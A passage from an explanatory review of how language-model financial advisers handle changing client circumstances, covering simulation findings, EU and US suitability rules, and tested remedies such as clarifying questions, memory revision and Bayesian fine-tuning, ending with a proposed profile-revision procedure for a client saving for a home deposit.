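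Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results. These results measure the advice, not what real people would do with it. The Korean pension experiment showed that people often move only about halfway towards a recommendation.

### How the advice responded to changed circumstances

When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by a similar percentage. In the researchers' benchmark economic model, spending barely falls because people draw on their savings until they find work. The simulated people could have done the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues report that those unemployed in their forties had average savings of about half a million dollars.

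The result was similar when the researchers added the person's full financial details to each request, so missing facts didn't cause the cut in spending. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner when the request was longer and more professional, told the model to act in the client's best interest, and referred to planning over a whole lifetime. This resembles HorizonBench's finding that models often have the relevant news but don't infer what it implies.

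The advice also did little to restore a portfolio's balance after the market moved. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in safer assets, and stocks rise by 20%. The stocks are now worth $72,000 out of $112,000, so their share has drifted from 60% to 64.3% without anyone deciding that it should. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated how much of this drift remained after a year's advice:

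actual change in stock share = a + b × drift

If b is 0, the adviser fully reverses the drift, here by selling $4,800 of stocks, and if b is 1, it does not correct the drift at all. The benchmark model's b was close to 0, and earlier research on real households had found a b of about 0.5. GPT-5.2's b was about 1.

The second model was told to move existing savings only if the advice explicitly said so, which could have produced this result artificially. But b stayed close to 1 when the researchers removed the second model and had GPT-5.2 give the amounts itself. It also stayed close to 1 with the professional request, which asked outright whether to transfer money between accounts. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 mostly advising people on where to put new savings.

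A single year's drift does little harm. By the cost formula from portfolio theory, a client with $50,000 and a risk aversion of 4 loses about $5 a year by holding 4.3 percentage points too much in stocks. The same habit would be much more serious for the client who needs $40,000 for a home deposit in two years, because protecting the deposit means moving $28,000 that is already in stocks. An adviser could record the new goal correctly, direct all new savings into cash and still leave the deposit exposed. The simulation did not include home purchases, so this is an inference, but it suggests that a test for lock-in should check the whole portfolio, not just the advice on new money.

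GPT-5.2's advice changed depending on the subjects people mentioned. The program assigned requests at random among people in similar positions, so the researchers could compare the advice for requests that mentioned a subject with the advice for those that didn't. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Subject mentioned | Share of income to save | Change in stock share |
|---|---:|---:|
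| The economy, such as inflation or a recession | about +4 | −2 |
| Financial hardship | about −10 | −1 |
| Attitude to risk | +0.4 | −2.1 |

The directions make sense, since people who are struggling can't save as much and people who fear a recession may want a larger reserve. The effects on stocks are tiny compared with those in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, where changing a risk answer by one step moved the advice by 20 to 28 points. The last row combines people who wrote "aggressive" with people who wrote "conservative", and their effects partly cancel out, so the two results don't conflict. A passing mention of a recession, at least, did not make GPT-5.2 stop recommending stocks.

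### Standard answers and guesses about the client

When requests were vague, GPT-5.2 often relied on rules of thumb. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of its recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, the yearly rate suggested by a well-known rule. With the professional request, in the earlier version of the simulation, only 15% of saving rates were multiples of 10% and 9% of withdrawals were at or below 4%. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study in which all seven chatbots tested recommended 4% to a 67-year-old retiree.

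The way people wrote their requests also affected their results. Simulated people who used only men's requests had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those who used only women's. The gap was similar between people with high and low scores on a financial quiz, and between people who had and hadn't used AI for financial advice before. First-time users wrote slightly less, and 61% of their descriptions contained a number, compared with 70% for experienced users. GPT-5.2 advised first-time users to save less. The differences by sex and quiz score arose mainly because it recommended fewer stocks to women and low scorers.

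To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers took the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's sex and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. Whichever label was added, the model recommended putting 0.92 percentage points less in stocks when a woman had written the request. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the recommended share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the request. So about two-thirds of the gap came from what people wrote and one-third from the label.

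The model may have used the label to infer a risk tolerance the person hadn't stated. In many surveys, women report lower risk tolerance than men on average, but that average is a poor guide to any one client. The effect is small, and one question about acceptable losses would give the adviser much better information.

### What European rules require

The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) set out how firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios should meet their duty of suitability under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The guidelines cover both human advisers and robo-advisers, and national regulators and firms must make every effort to comply with them.

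Several of the guidelines concern errors in the first answer. Firms should not rely too much on clients' assessments of themselves. They should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. By that standard, the American question with four statements about "substantial" or "average" risk would be a poor basis for advice.

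Firms should also compare a client's answers with one another and contact the client about any significant contradiction, such as a cautious attitude combined with ambitious goals. A robo-adviser could alert clients when their answers seem inconsistent, or flag the answers for staff to follow up. Such a check might have caught the contradiction when the participant in the laboratory study asked for non-cyclical stocks and then chose a cyclical sector.

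A firm that fills in a client's answers from past transactions should use only objective and reliable information and let the client correct every answer. ESMA also warns firms against guessing at a client's experience. In the tests described earlier, some AI memories recorded the AI's own suggestions as the client's preferences, which would be hard to reconcile with this approach.

A firm with a continuing client relationship needs a procedure that defines which information it will update, how often, and what it will do when new information arrives or the client doesn't reply. ESMA leaves the frequency to the firm but suggests more frequent updates for clients whose profiles allow riskier products. Events such as retirement can also prompt an update. Relevant information includes a new child, job security and the need to pay for a future commitment, such as ESMA's example of a property purchase.

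If a client mentions a home purchase in conversation, the firm's procedure for updating client profiles should cover it, but the firm has to notice the remark first. ESMA's examples of how to update a profile are periodic meetings and questionnaires, in which the firm asks the questions. Clients who talk to an AI adviser every week will mention most of their news between those occasions, so the developer would need a way to detect relevant remarks and start the update.

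The guidelines also guard against changing a profile too readily, but the risk they address is sales pressure rather than random error. A salesperson might persuade a cautious client to claim a higher risk tolerance so that a profitable product appears suitable. ESMA therefore suggests checking for profiles that change very often, soon after a previous change, or just before a recommended investment, and referring such cases to compliance staff.

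The same check could catch a client who is reacting to a frightening headline. But ESMA describes the danger as an update "without there being a real modification in the client's situation", and an honest correction would also fit that description. The check is therefore useful mainly as a chance to ask why the answer changed.

Finally, firms should tell clients when new information changes their profile, and whether the new profile is riskier or more conservative. This is a useful safeguard when the client only implied the change. If an adviser wrongly treats a home purchase as a sign of general caution, the client can object before the retirement money moves into cash.

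### What American rules require

The American rules depend on who gives the advice. In February 2017, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published guidance for robo-advisers, which the SEC (2017) described as registered investment advisers that use algorithms to give advice online, often with little human contact. According to *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the guidance treats them as fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interests.

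The guidance suggests how robo-advisers can meet existing duties. They should consider whether their questions collect enough information and whether they deal with inconsistent answers. They should also explain how and when clients should update their answers. ESMA's advice on online questionnaires is very similar.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, published its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* in March 2016. It recommended assessing clients' willingness and ability to take risk separately, resolving contradictory answers, and periodically asking clients whether their profile had changed. The report presented these as good practice and created no new legal duties. The law firm Orrick considers it more prescriptive than the SEC's guidance.

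Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, binds brokers who recommend investments to individuals. A broker must have reasonable grounds to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's time horizon, need for cash, risk tolerance and other parts of their profile. The duty applies when the broker makes the recommendation. A broker who has not agreed to monitor the account does not have to ask later whether the customer's plans have changed.

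A robo-adviser that manages portfolios has a stronger reason to keep asking clients to review their profiles. An optional SEC rule from 1997 lets a service that manages many clients' money in similar ways avoid the stricter rules for investment funds if it meets certain conditions. These include asking every client at least once a year whether their finances or goals have changed, and reminding them every quarter to report any changes.

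An annual question would come too late for some clients. Someone who decides in February to buy a home and is asked in December will have kept the deposit in stocks for ten months, unless they responded to a reminder. A yearly question suits risk tolerance better, because it is close to the interval that worked best in the model by Capponi and colleagues when personal changes were small.

### Where general-purpose chatbots fit

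These rules apply to the provider and the service, whatever technology is used. ESMA's definition of robo-advice covers any automated system that clients use to get investment advice from a firm. If a language model in a bank's app recommends investments to individual customers, the bank has the same duties as if an employee had recommended them. A disclaimer doesn't remove those duties, because ESMA judges a service by what it actually provides.

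If the developer of a general-purpose chatbot isn't authorised as an investment firm or bank, neither the guidelines nor the SEC's guidance for registered advisers is addressed to it. Whether the developer should be authorised or registered is a separate legal question that depends on what the chatbot does.

Under MiFID II, investment advice means a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments. Explaining what an index fund is does not qualify, but telling someone with $50,000 to buy a named fund looks much closer to advice. GPT-5.2 sometimes named specific products without prompting, which also moves closer to advice. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, 7% of its replies named investment products from Vanguard, a large fund company, although fewer than 3% of respondents had mentioned any specific product.

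In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but exempts genuine publishers. In 1985 the Supreme Court read this exemption to protect newsletters whose advice was not tailored to individual readers. A chatbot that fits a portfolio to a user's age, savings and plans is more like an adviser than a newsletter in that respect. But its developer can argue that users pay for a general assistant, if they pay at all, and not for investment advice.

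The distinction between one-off and continuing advice is also harder to apply to a chatbot. A robo-adviser holds and manages the client's money, so the relationship is continuing. A chatbot with no memory gives one-off advice, and users have to describe themselves again each time, which gives them a chance to mention what has changed. With a memory, users can skip much of that repetition, but they may then assume that the chatbot is keeping track of their plans as a continuing adviser would, although nobody has agreed to review the profile or ask about changes.

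Access to a user's bank accounts could fill some of the gaps. If salary payments stopped, a chatbot would have evidence of a job loss that the user hadn't mentioned. The accounts would reveal less about a planned purchase, which may leave no trace until the user pays the deposit. A drop in share purchases could result from fear, a new baby or a broken boiler. Linked accounts are therefore most useful for updating risk capacity and for prompting questions about goals and risk tolerance.

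It is hard to tell how often advisers already in use act on outdated profiles. ESMA does not require firms to report whether they comply with its guidelines, so the rules don't produce a public count. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues doesn't measure this either, because it gave GPT-5.2 fresh figures every year. Firms could estimate the frequency from their records by checking how long it takes to update a client's profile after the client first mentions a new goal, and how long it then takes to update the portfolio.

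## Tests of remedies: warning the model, asking the client and updating the profile

When an adviser acts on a client's outdated or mistaken answers, a developer can change how the prompt describes those answers, have the adviser ask the client, or change how the adviser stores and revises the profile. Researchers have tested all three kinds of remedy, but mostly one at a time and often outside finance.

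### A warning that answers are unreliable

The simplest remedy is to add a line to the prompt. For 200 of the American households in their audit, Bakshi and colleagues told the seven models that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The table shows how the warning changed the swing and the average recommended stock share, in percentage points.

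| Model | Swing without warning | Swing with warning | Change in average stock share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11.2 | 5.2 | +6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.3 | 8.0 | +3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.6 | 14.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.9 | 12.4 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.4 | 12.4 | +3.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 16.9 | 9.7 | +8.8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 18.1 | 9.4 | +7.7 |

The warning worked well for several models if judged only by the swing. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing came close to the 4.6 points that the formula for noisy answers would justify. But the warning also raised the average stock share in six of the seven models, mainly because they recommended more stocks to the most cautious clients. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% in stocks to 22%. For those who had chosen either of the two boldest statements, it fell by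 6 to 8 points.

The formula moves each estimate towards what the client's circumstances predict, and applying it would have changed the average recommendation by only about 2 points. The models instead moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. They relied less on the client's answer and more on age, and gave wealth only slightly more weight. For a client with $50,000 who refuses all risk, the warning would raise the amount in stocks from $2,000 to $11,000, so a 30% fall in stocks would cost the client $3,300 instead of $600.

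Bakshi and colleagues also divided the swing by the spread, the standard deviation of the recommendations across clients, because an adviser that ignored its clients would have no swing. Among the American households, this ratio fell clearly for four models.

It did not fall for any of the models advising the participants from Basel and Berlin, and it rose for both Claude models. Those profiles contained little besides the risk rating, so a model that discounted the rating had almost nothing else to use. Claude Haiku 5.5 raised its average recommendation by 16 points. The two groups differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a warning is especially risky when the adviser has little information about the client.

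A developer could instead discount the answer in ordinary code and give the model the adjusted figure. Bakshi and colleagues prefer this because the developer can check the calculation and explain it to the client, but they did not test it.

### Three more questions about money

The Basel and Berlin participants had also said how likely they would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund, 5% in a conservative stock and 10% in government bonds. Adding these answers to the prompt reduced the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points in six models, although for Gemini 3.8 Flash the reduction could be due to chance. It also lowered the average recommended stock share by 6 to 12 points in all seven models.

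The advice also varied less between clients, so the ratio of swing to spread did not detectably change for six models and fell slightly for Mistral Large 4. The extra answers made the advice more cautious but did not clearly help the models distinguish between clients.

This is weak evidence against asking more questions in general. Each of the three questions was about a different product, whereas the theoretical case for asking several questions depends on them all measuring the same attitude. A tested questionnaire might do better, but Bakshi and colleagues did not try one.

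### One question about the change

A warning applies equally to a client who ticked the wrong box and a client whose attitude has changed. Bakshi and colleagues scripted three scenarios for each of 200 households to test whether a clarifying question could tell these clients apart. The prompt always showed the household's real 2007 answer as its previous answer.

- **Stable:** today's answer matches the previous one, and the client confirms that nothing has changed.
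- **Mistaken:** today's answer is one step away, and the client explains that they misunderstood the statements and that the previous answer still holds.
- **Changed:** today's answer is also one step away, but the client says that they have reconsidered and that the change is deliberate.

Each time, the adviser asked which statement best described the client now and whether any difference came from a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty.

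The stable and mistaken clients have the same attitude to risk, so any difference between their recommendations is unwanted. The changed client's recommendation should differ from the stable client's in the direction of the change. The table gives both differences in percentage points, averaged over the seven models.

| What the model received | Unwanted swing | Response to a confirmed change |
|---|---:|---:|
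| The two answers, with no explanation | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The same, with the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The question and the client's reply, as a conversation | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| The question and reply, written into one prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

Warning the model roughly halved both the unwanted swing in its advice and its response to a real change, because it could not distinguish a mistaken client from one who had changed. Asking the client removed nearly all of the unwanted swing and kept the full response to a real change. Much of the remaining 1.9-point swing is probably randomness, since repeating an identical prompt moved the models' advice by an average of 1.1 to 4.3 points.

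The question also helped the clients who had the most to gain. The unwanted swing fell from 41.9 points to 2.5 for clients under 40, and from 40.2 to 0.8 for those whose previous answer ruled out all risk. The main side effect was that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to the stable client after asking.

Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked as well as a conversation. An adviser could therefore save the client's explanation in the profile and use it months later. Saving only the new answer would lose the information that made the remedy work.

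This test is a best case because the scripted clients knew why their answers differed and said so plainly. A real client might say only that they feel less sure lately. The question listed "uncertainty" as a possible reason, but no scripted client gave it. Bakshi and colleagues also supplied the question, so the test does not show whether a model would ask it unprompted.

Asking clients whether a change is deliberate is a good way to catch mistakes, but it cannot show how long a new attitude will last. A frightened client who wants to sell after a crash may sincerely say the change is deliberate, and the models would then cut the stock share by as much as they would for a lasting change.

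### Restating what the client has said

When requirements arrive over several messages, a program can repeat them for the model. Laban and Hayashi tested this with two older models on programming, database, software-command and maths tasks. In one version, the simulated user restated every requirement in a final message. In another, each message repeated all the earlier requirements and added a new one. The table shows scores out of 100.

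| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole request at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| In pieces, all restated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. Repeating everything in each message recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Laban and Hayashi call restating at the end unrealistic because a program can't predict which message will be the last. But an adviser could restate the client's requirements just before recommending a portfolio, without having to predict when the conversation will end.

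Neither method worked as well as starting a new conversation with the full list, probably because the model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said and take it to a new conversation. An AI adviser could do this automatically by generating each recommendation from the current profile in a fresh prompt.

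Making the models less random was not enough to make them consistent. At the lowest randomness setting, the gap between GPT-4o's better and worse attempts shrank from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it got the whole request at once, but was still about 30 points when the request came in pieces.

The simulated users only added requirements, so these tests did not cover the danger of restating a requirement that is out of date. If retirement is still listed as the goal for all the money after the client's plans have changed, repeating the list will make the outdated goal more prominent, so the adviser has to revise the list before restating it.

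### Deciding which notes still hold

Chao and colleagues built a memory system called CUPMEM to do this kind of revision. Most memory systems leave the model to reconcile old and new notes when a question arrives. CUPMEM does so earlier, when the user mentions something new:

1. It extracts the new fact and searches for notes that the fact could affect, including notes on other subjects. A move to another city, for example, leads it to check the note about the user's commute.
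2. A language model decides whether each of those notes still holds, is outdated, needs replacing or is now uncertain.
3. When the user asks for something, the system answers from the notes that still hold. It treats outdated notes as history, and does not assume that an uncertain one is true.

For the client who plans to buy a home, such a system should replace "all for retirement" and keep "comfortable with risk". If the plan is vague, the system could mark the goal as uncertain.

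Chao and colleagues ran CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini on the test on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had done best. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Question | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Both messages about the same fact** | | | |
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 30% | 91% | 92% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 0% | 78% | 30% |
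| Makes an ordinary request | 11% | 32% | 71% |
| **New fact undermines a different one** | | | |
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 10% | 89% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 0% | 75% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request | 2% | 43% | 55% |
| **Overall** | 9% | 68% | 55% |

With CUPMEM, a small, old model became much better at rejecting outdated assumptions than a far stronger one. But the model still failed most of the ordinary requests, and a client who has mentioned a home purchase is likely to make that kind of request next, for example by asking how to invest a bonus. A stronger model might use the revised notes better, but the paper reports results only with GPT-4o-mini.

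Every scenario in the test included a change, so a system that discarded notes too readily would lose few points. An adviser with this fault would treat every new job or house viewing as a reason to rebuild the portfolio. The score of 68% therefore mainly measures whether CUPMEM notices changes and gives little indication of how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Finding the wrong note after a client objects

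Morosini and colleagues designed a system called Loci to find the faulty note after a user rejects a suggestion. Loci assigns a probability to each thing the user might really want. A note's score is the total probability of the things it rules out.

Suppose a client rejects a plan with 70% in stocks. The adviser has noted "all for retirement" and "comfortable with risk". It now estimates a 60% probability that the client needs some of the money soon, 25% that the client has become more cautious, 10% that both are true, and 5% that neither is. The retirement note is wrong in the first and third cases, so its score, the probability that it is wrong, is 70%. The risk note is wrong in the second and third cases, so its score is 35%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because both notes can be wrong at once.

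The developer sets two thresholds. Loci keeps a note that scores below the lower one, drops a note that scores above the higher one, and asks the user about any note that scores in between. With thresholds of 30% and 90%, the adviser in the example would first ask what the money is for.

After a failure in simulated conversations on four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative. However, it assumes that the user's goal stays the same and that the user's confirmation is always reliable. It also starts only when the user objects. The laboratory study with the Llama adviser suggests that many clients would not notice advice that doesn't suit them, so an adviser can't rely on objections alone.

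### Rewriting the profile after every message

A simpler method is to have the model rewrite its profile of the user after each message. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried this in a test of how much simulated users like a model's replies. Each of the 50 simulated users had ten conversations with each model and rated its replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as tone, length and humour.

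The running profile raised GPT-5's average rating from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91. These were already the two best models, and the other three did not improve. The gains are small, and Rahman and colleagues give no margin of error for them.

Having more notes did not guarantee better replies either. Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 recalled only 17 with 86% accuracy, but users preferred DeepSeek's replies by a wide margin. The users' personalities never changed, so the test shows whether a model can refine its picture of someone, but not whether it can replace an outdated one.

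### Training models to revise their beliefs

All of these remedies leave the model unchanged. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to learn about a user gradually. In their test, an assistant recommended one of three flights in each of five rounds and then saw which one the simulated user preferred. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

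The researchers first wrote an ordinary program that learns by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The program starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. After each choice the user makes, it rules out the sets that would have led to a different choice. Early on, many sets remain and the program often guesses wrong.

They then trained three small open models to imitate the program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and trained other copies on the users' actual choices for comparison. The table shows how often each version recommended the right flight after five rounds. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the program was right 81% of the time.

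| Model | Untrained | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the program's imperfect guesses than from right answers. Qiu and colleagues explain this by suggesting that imitating the guesses should teach a model to remain uncertain while there is little evidence. The right answer in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, so a model that learns to give it may also learn to commit too early.

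The skill carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the models that had imitated the program recommended the right hotel 59% to 66% of the time, compared with 36% to 41% for the untrained versions. They also did better at recommending real products from an online shop.

When 500 real people chose flights, the trained models improved from round to round and the untrained ones did not. The untrained models still started well, because most people want cheap flights. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) give the assumption that people want cheap flights as an example of a rule of thumb that models use instead of learning about the individual. Similarly, an adviser that assumed every young client wanted mostly stocks would be right often enough to seem attentive to each client.

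Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined what the trained Gemma models had learned. The model trained to imitate the program agreed with it in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. The researchers also read estimates of the user's preferences from the model's internal activity, and altering these estimates somewhat changed its recommendations. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to form estimates of the user's preferences that it can use.

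In both studies, the user's preferences never changed. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that shuffling the order of a user's earlier choices did not detectably change the models' accuracy. That is correct for a user with fixed preferences, but it could be a serious fault in an adviser, because a client who was bold for five years and has recently become cautious needs different advice from one who changed in the opposite direction.

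An invented example shows how much the assumption of fixed preferences matters. Suppose an adviser asks a client every year whether they are bold or cautious, and each answer has an 80% chance of being right. The client says "bold" five times and then "cautious" three times. The table gives the probability that the client is bold now, calculated using Bayes' rule.

| Answers so far | If clients never change | If there is a 10% chance of change each year |
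|---|---:|---:|
| Five "bold" | 99.9% | 96% |
| Then one "cautious" | 99.6% | 63% |
| Then a second "cautious" | 98.5% | 27% |
| Then a third "cautious" | 94% | 11% |

After three years of cautious answers from a client, an adviser that rules out change would still be almost certain that the client was bold, even though its arithmetic would be correct. To avoid this kind of lock-in, developers would have to train models on simulated clients who change about as often as real clients do.

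### What asking and updating cost

A clarifying question works only if the client tolerates it. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people talked to five AI health coaches. Two of the coaches mostly asked questions before recommending anything. Participants cut short 58% and 71% of their conversations with these two, compared with 16% to 26% for the other three. One participant said the questioning made the conversation feel one-sided.

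The most popular coaches also asked questions, but they made recommendations along the way and asked participants for their opinion of each one. About two-thirds of participants ranked one of these coaches first. So a single question with a provisional recommendation is unlikely to put many clients off. The adviser should still ask only when the reply could noticeably change the portfolio, as the earlier calculation of a question's value suggested.

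Discounting a client's answer can do a different kind of harm. The client who refuses all risk and is told to put 22% in stocks may have meant it, although taking every answer literally would harm clients who misread the question. Bakshi and colleagues conclude that an adviser should become steadier by learning more about the client rather than by trusting the client less. The adviser can temporarily discount an unexplained answer, tell the client it has done so, and follow the client's wishes once they confirm them.

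Asking the client to confirm a change helps less when the client is panicking. An adviser that updates instantly may sell stocks just after a crash, but one that waits may leave a client whose risk tolerance really has fallen with too much risk. By the earlier cost calculation, a client with $50,000 whose risk aversion has doubled loses the equivalent of about $98 by staying at 78% in stocks for three months. Moving to 52% for that period would reduce the loss to about $11. If the panic passes, the move will have cost about $22.

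These sums leave out trading costs and taxes, but they suggest that moving part of the way and asking again in a few months is a cheap precaution. None of the tests in this section included such a waiting period. It would apply only to changes in attitude, not to changes in circumstances such as a job loss. A client who still wants to sell after hearing the reasons for waiting should be able to, since otherwise the precaution also overrides the client's wishes.

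### A revision procedure for the home deposit

The procedure below combines several of these remedies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses the example of the client with $50,000 saved for retirement, 70% of it in stocks, who is comfortable with risk. In May, while asking about mortgages, the client mentions that they want to buy a home in two years and use $40,000 of their savings as the deposit.

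1. **Detect the conflict.** The adviser compares the remark with every note in the profile, as CUPMEM would. The plan conflicts with "all for retirement" and with the note that the client won't need the money for decades. It doesn't conflict with "comfortable with risk".
2. **Ask.** The adviser asks whether the $40,000 has to be available in two years or whether the purchase could wait if the market fell. It adds that if the date is firm, it would move the deposit out of stocks. It doesn't ask about risk tolerance, because nothing suggests that this has changed.
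3. **Record the answer.** The client says that the date is firm. The adviser saves the new facts with the date and the reason, and keeps the old ones marked as outdated.
4. **Recompute.** The adviser works out the portfolio again from the revised profile, in a fresh prompt or with ordinary program code, rather than adjusting its old recommendation. The $40,000 goes into cash. Of the other $10,000, 70% stays in stocks.
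5. **Tell the client what changed.** The adviser explains that it now recommends $7,000 in stocks instead of $35,000, which means selling $28,000. It says that this is because of the home and that it still regards the client as comfortable with risk. It asks the client to correct anything that is wrong before they sell.

After the third step, the profile would look like this:

| Item | January record | Current record | Source of the current record |
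|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | All for retirement | $40,000 for a home deposit, the rest for retirement | Client confirmed on May 3 |
| When needed | Decades from now | $40,000 in two years, the rest decades from now | Client confirmed on May 3 |
| Firmness of the home plan | None recorded | Date is firm | Client's reply on May 3 |
| Risk tolerance | Comfortable with risk | Unchanged | Client's answer on January 12 |

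The last column prevents two of the errors from the memory tests. It shows that the client, not the adviser, supplied each fact, and how old each fact is. If the client later asks which stock fund to add "since this is all for retirement", the adviser can point to what the client said in May and ask whether the home plan has fallen through.

The adviser would respond differently to other replies in the second step. If the home is only an idea, the adviser marks the goal as uncertain, leaves the portfolio alone and asks again in a few months. If the client's parents are going to pay the deposit, the adviser records that so it won't raise the matter again. If the client adds that the stock market has been making them nervous, the adviser still protects the deposit immediately, but handles the nervousness separately and applies any waiting period only to the remaining $10,000.

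Detection is probably the weakest step. If the adviser doesn't connect a question about mortgages with the retirement portfolio, it won't ask the client a follow-up question, and the other steps won't happen. As a safeguard, it could ask before any large recommendation whether the client expects to need some of the money within five years. This adds one short question and doesn't depend on the adviser noticing a hint.

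A procedure can be unreliable even when each of its steps is fairly reliable. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all five would work only 59% of the time. A proper test would therefore run the whole procedure and check the final portfolio. It would need to include clients who have a firm date for buying a home, clients who are only daydreaming about one, clients who ticked the wrong box and clients who are frightened by a headline.
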